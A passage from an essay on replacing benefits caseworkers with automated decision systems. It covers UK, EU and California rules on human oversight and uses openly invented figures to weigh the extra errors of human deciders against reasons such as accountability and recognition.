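Britain has moved in the other direction with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations make most significant decisions by machine as long as they tell people, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention. Stricter conditions remain for health data and other sensitive information. The Act also treats a decision as solely automated unless a person was meaningfully involved, so it is not enough for someone to approve the machine's decision without considering it.

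The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and an office that uses one must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Anyone significantly harmed by a decision based on such a system can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. As Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the Act mentions automation bias by name. But a reviewer who is aware of a bias may still be unable to resist it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that both the Act and Article 22 depend on human oversight, although a machine's score can sway the person checking it.

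The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a law on using automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, which will apply from July 2027. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system for such decisions. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the result, and can't use the result if that person finds it inaccurate or can't corroborate it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that a machine was the main basis for the decision and that a human reviewed it. In court,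 if the worker shows that the employer used a system, the employer must prove that it complied with the law or did not rely primarily on the system.

The law has weaknesses. The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies". The law also lets the reviewer corroborate a result with the same data that produced it, so she could repeat the machine's mistake. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring and promotion.

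The California law applies to public employers too. If the benefits office were in California, a person would have to corroborate a machine's findings before the office could fire a caseworker based on them. The law would not help a claimant if a machine denied them an income.

### What keeping caseworkers would cost

Some invented figures show what is at stake in the director's choice. Suppose the office receives 100,000 claims a year, and the caseworkers would get 6,000 wrong while the machine would get 3,000 wrong. If 40% of the people the machine wrongs ask for review and 70% of those succeed, caseworkers correct 840 mistakes. They also make some new ones. If 5% of the other 97,000 claimants ask for review and caseworkers wrongly change 4% of those decisions, they add 194 mistakes. The number remaining is

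3,000 − 840 + 194 = 2,354

so keeping human deciders would cost 3,646 more mistakes a year.

This comparison is unfair to the caseworkers, because only the machine's decisions are reviewed. If colleagues reviewed the caseworkers' decisions on the same terms, they would correct 1,680 mistakes and add 188, leaving 4,508. Having caseworkers decide would then result in 2,154 more mistakes than having the machine decide.

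In general, let H be the number of first decisions that caseworkers get wrong and M the number that the machine gets wrong. Let a be the share of wronged claimants who ask for review and s the share of those who succeed. Let b be the share of other claimants who ask, and w the share of those whose decisions reviewers wrongly change. If both kinds of decision get the same review, keeping human deciders costs

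(H − M)(1 − as − bw)

extra mistakes. The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Mistakes left with caseworkers | Mistakes left with the machine | Cost of keeping caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the machine's decisions get a review | 6,000 | 2,354 | 3,646 |
| Both get the same review | 4,508 | 2,354 | 2,154 |
| Same review, but only 10% of wronged claimants ask | 5,768 | 2,984 | 2,784 |
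| Same review, but the machine gets 5,000 wrong in real use | 4,508 | 3,790 | 718 |
| Same review, and machine advice cuts the caseworkers' mistakes to 4,000 | 3,072 | 2,354 | 718 |

The director should therefore find out whether the machine does as well on new claims as it did on old ones, and whether caseworkers using its advice would do nearly as well. She should also find out what share of the claimants it wrongs ask for review. If fewer than about 9% did, and the other figures stayed the same, review would add more mistakes than it corrected.

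The totals also don't distinguish wrongful refusals from wrongful payments. Suppose 2,000 of the caseworkers' 6,000 mistakes are wrongful refusals and the rest are wrongful payments, while 2,700 of the machine's 3,000 are wrongful refusals. People rarely complain about being paid too much, so assume that only those who were wrongly refused ask for review, at the same rates as before. After review, 1,440 sick people would still be without the allowance under the caseworkers and 1,944 under the machine. An office that reported only its total error rate would count the machine as a success because it made half as many mistakes, even though it left 504 more sick people without the allowance.

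Careful review takes much less staff time than deciding every claim by hand. In the first example, 6,050 people ask for a review. If a caseworker spends an hour on each file and works 1,500 hours a year, the office needs about four caseworkers for the reviews, compared with 67 to spend an hour on every claim. The director could double the time for each review by adding four caseworkers, so she would have little excuse for rushing the reviews.

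### Which reasons could justify the price

If the mistakes are of similar kinds and both deciders get the same review, keeping caseworkers results in 2,154 more mistakes a year. Neither the incentive reason nor the knowledge reason, as it applies to individual claims, can justify these extra mistakes, because the figures already include any benefit from caseworkers' greater care or knowledge. If experience of illness would help someone choose a better evidence setting, the office can put people with that experience on the panel that chooses it.

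Accountability doesn't require a caseworker for every claim if the director defends the system's settings before the tribunal and has the power to change them. A lack of authorisation, however, is a reason not to start the system, however accurate it is, until the legislature acts. A year's delay would result in 2,154 more mistakes, which is a good reason for the legislature to hurry but doesn't entitle the director to go ahead without authorisation.

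Role-reversibility and recognition are the reasons most likely to justify accepting the extra mistakes human deciders make, because their defenders value them apart from their effect on mistakes. Suppose the office refuses 30,000 claims and caseworkers give serious thought to 60% of them. Then 18,000 people receive serious attention, about eight for each extra mistake. For someone about to apply, a human decider raises the chance of a wrong result from about 2.4% to 4.5%. Some people would accept that to have a person consider them. For a routine claim, the added risk doesn't seem worth taking, especially if anyone who wants a person can get one by asking for review.

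Using caseworkers is a better trade-off for decisions that condemn someone, such as a finding that a claimant lied about her illness. If these made up 1,000 of the 100,000 claims and the difference in error rates was the same, reserving them for caseworkers would cause about 22 more mistakes a year. An office can use different deciders for different decisions, and the argument for a human is strongest where there are few cases and each one matters a great deal to the person's standing.

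*Better together* (2025) argues that including people in AI decisions is a normative and political choice, and might remain one even if machines could do all the oversight. A legislature could reasonably accept greater losses to keep human deciders than these figures suggest, provided it knew what those losses were and who would bear them. The people who would go without the allowance because of the extra mistakes should have a say in that decision.

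Having caseworkers decide a tenth of all claims would keep the office able to take the work back from the machine, but it would lead to about 215 more mistakes a year. If the office chose those claims at random, it could also compare the caseworkers' decisions with the machine's on similar claims.
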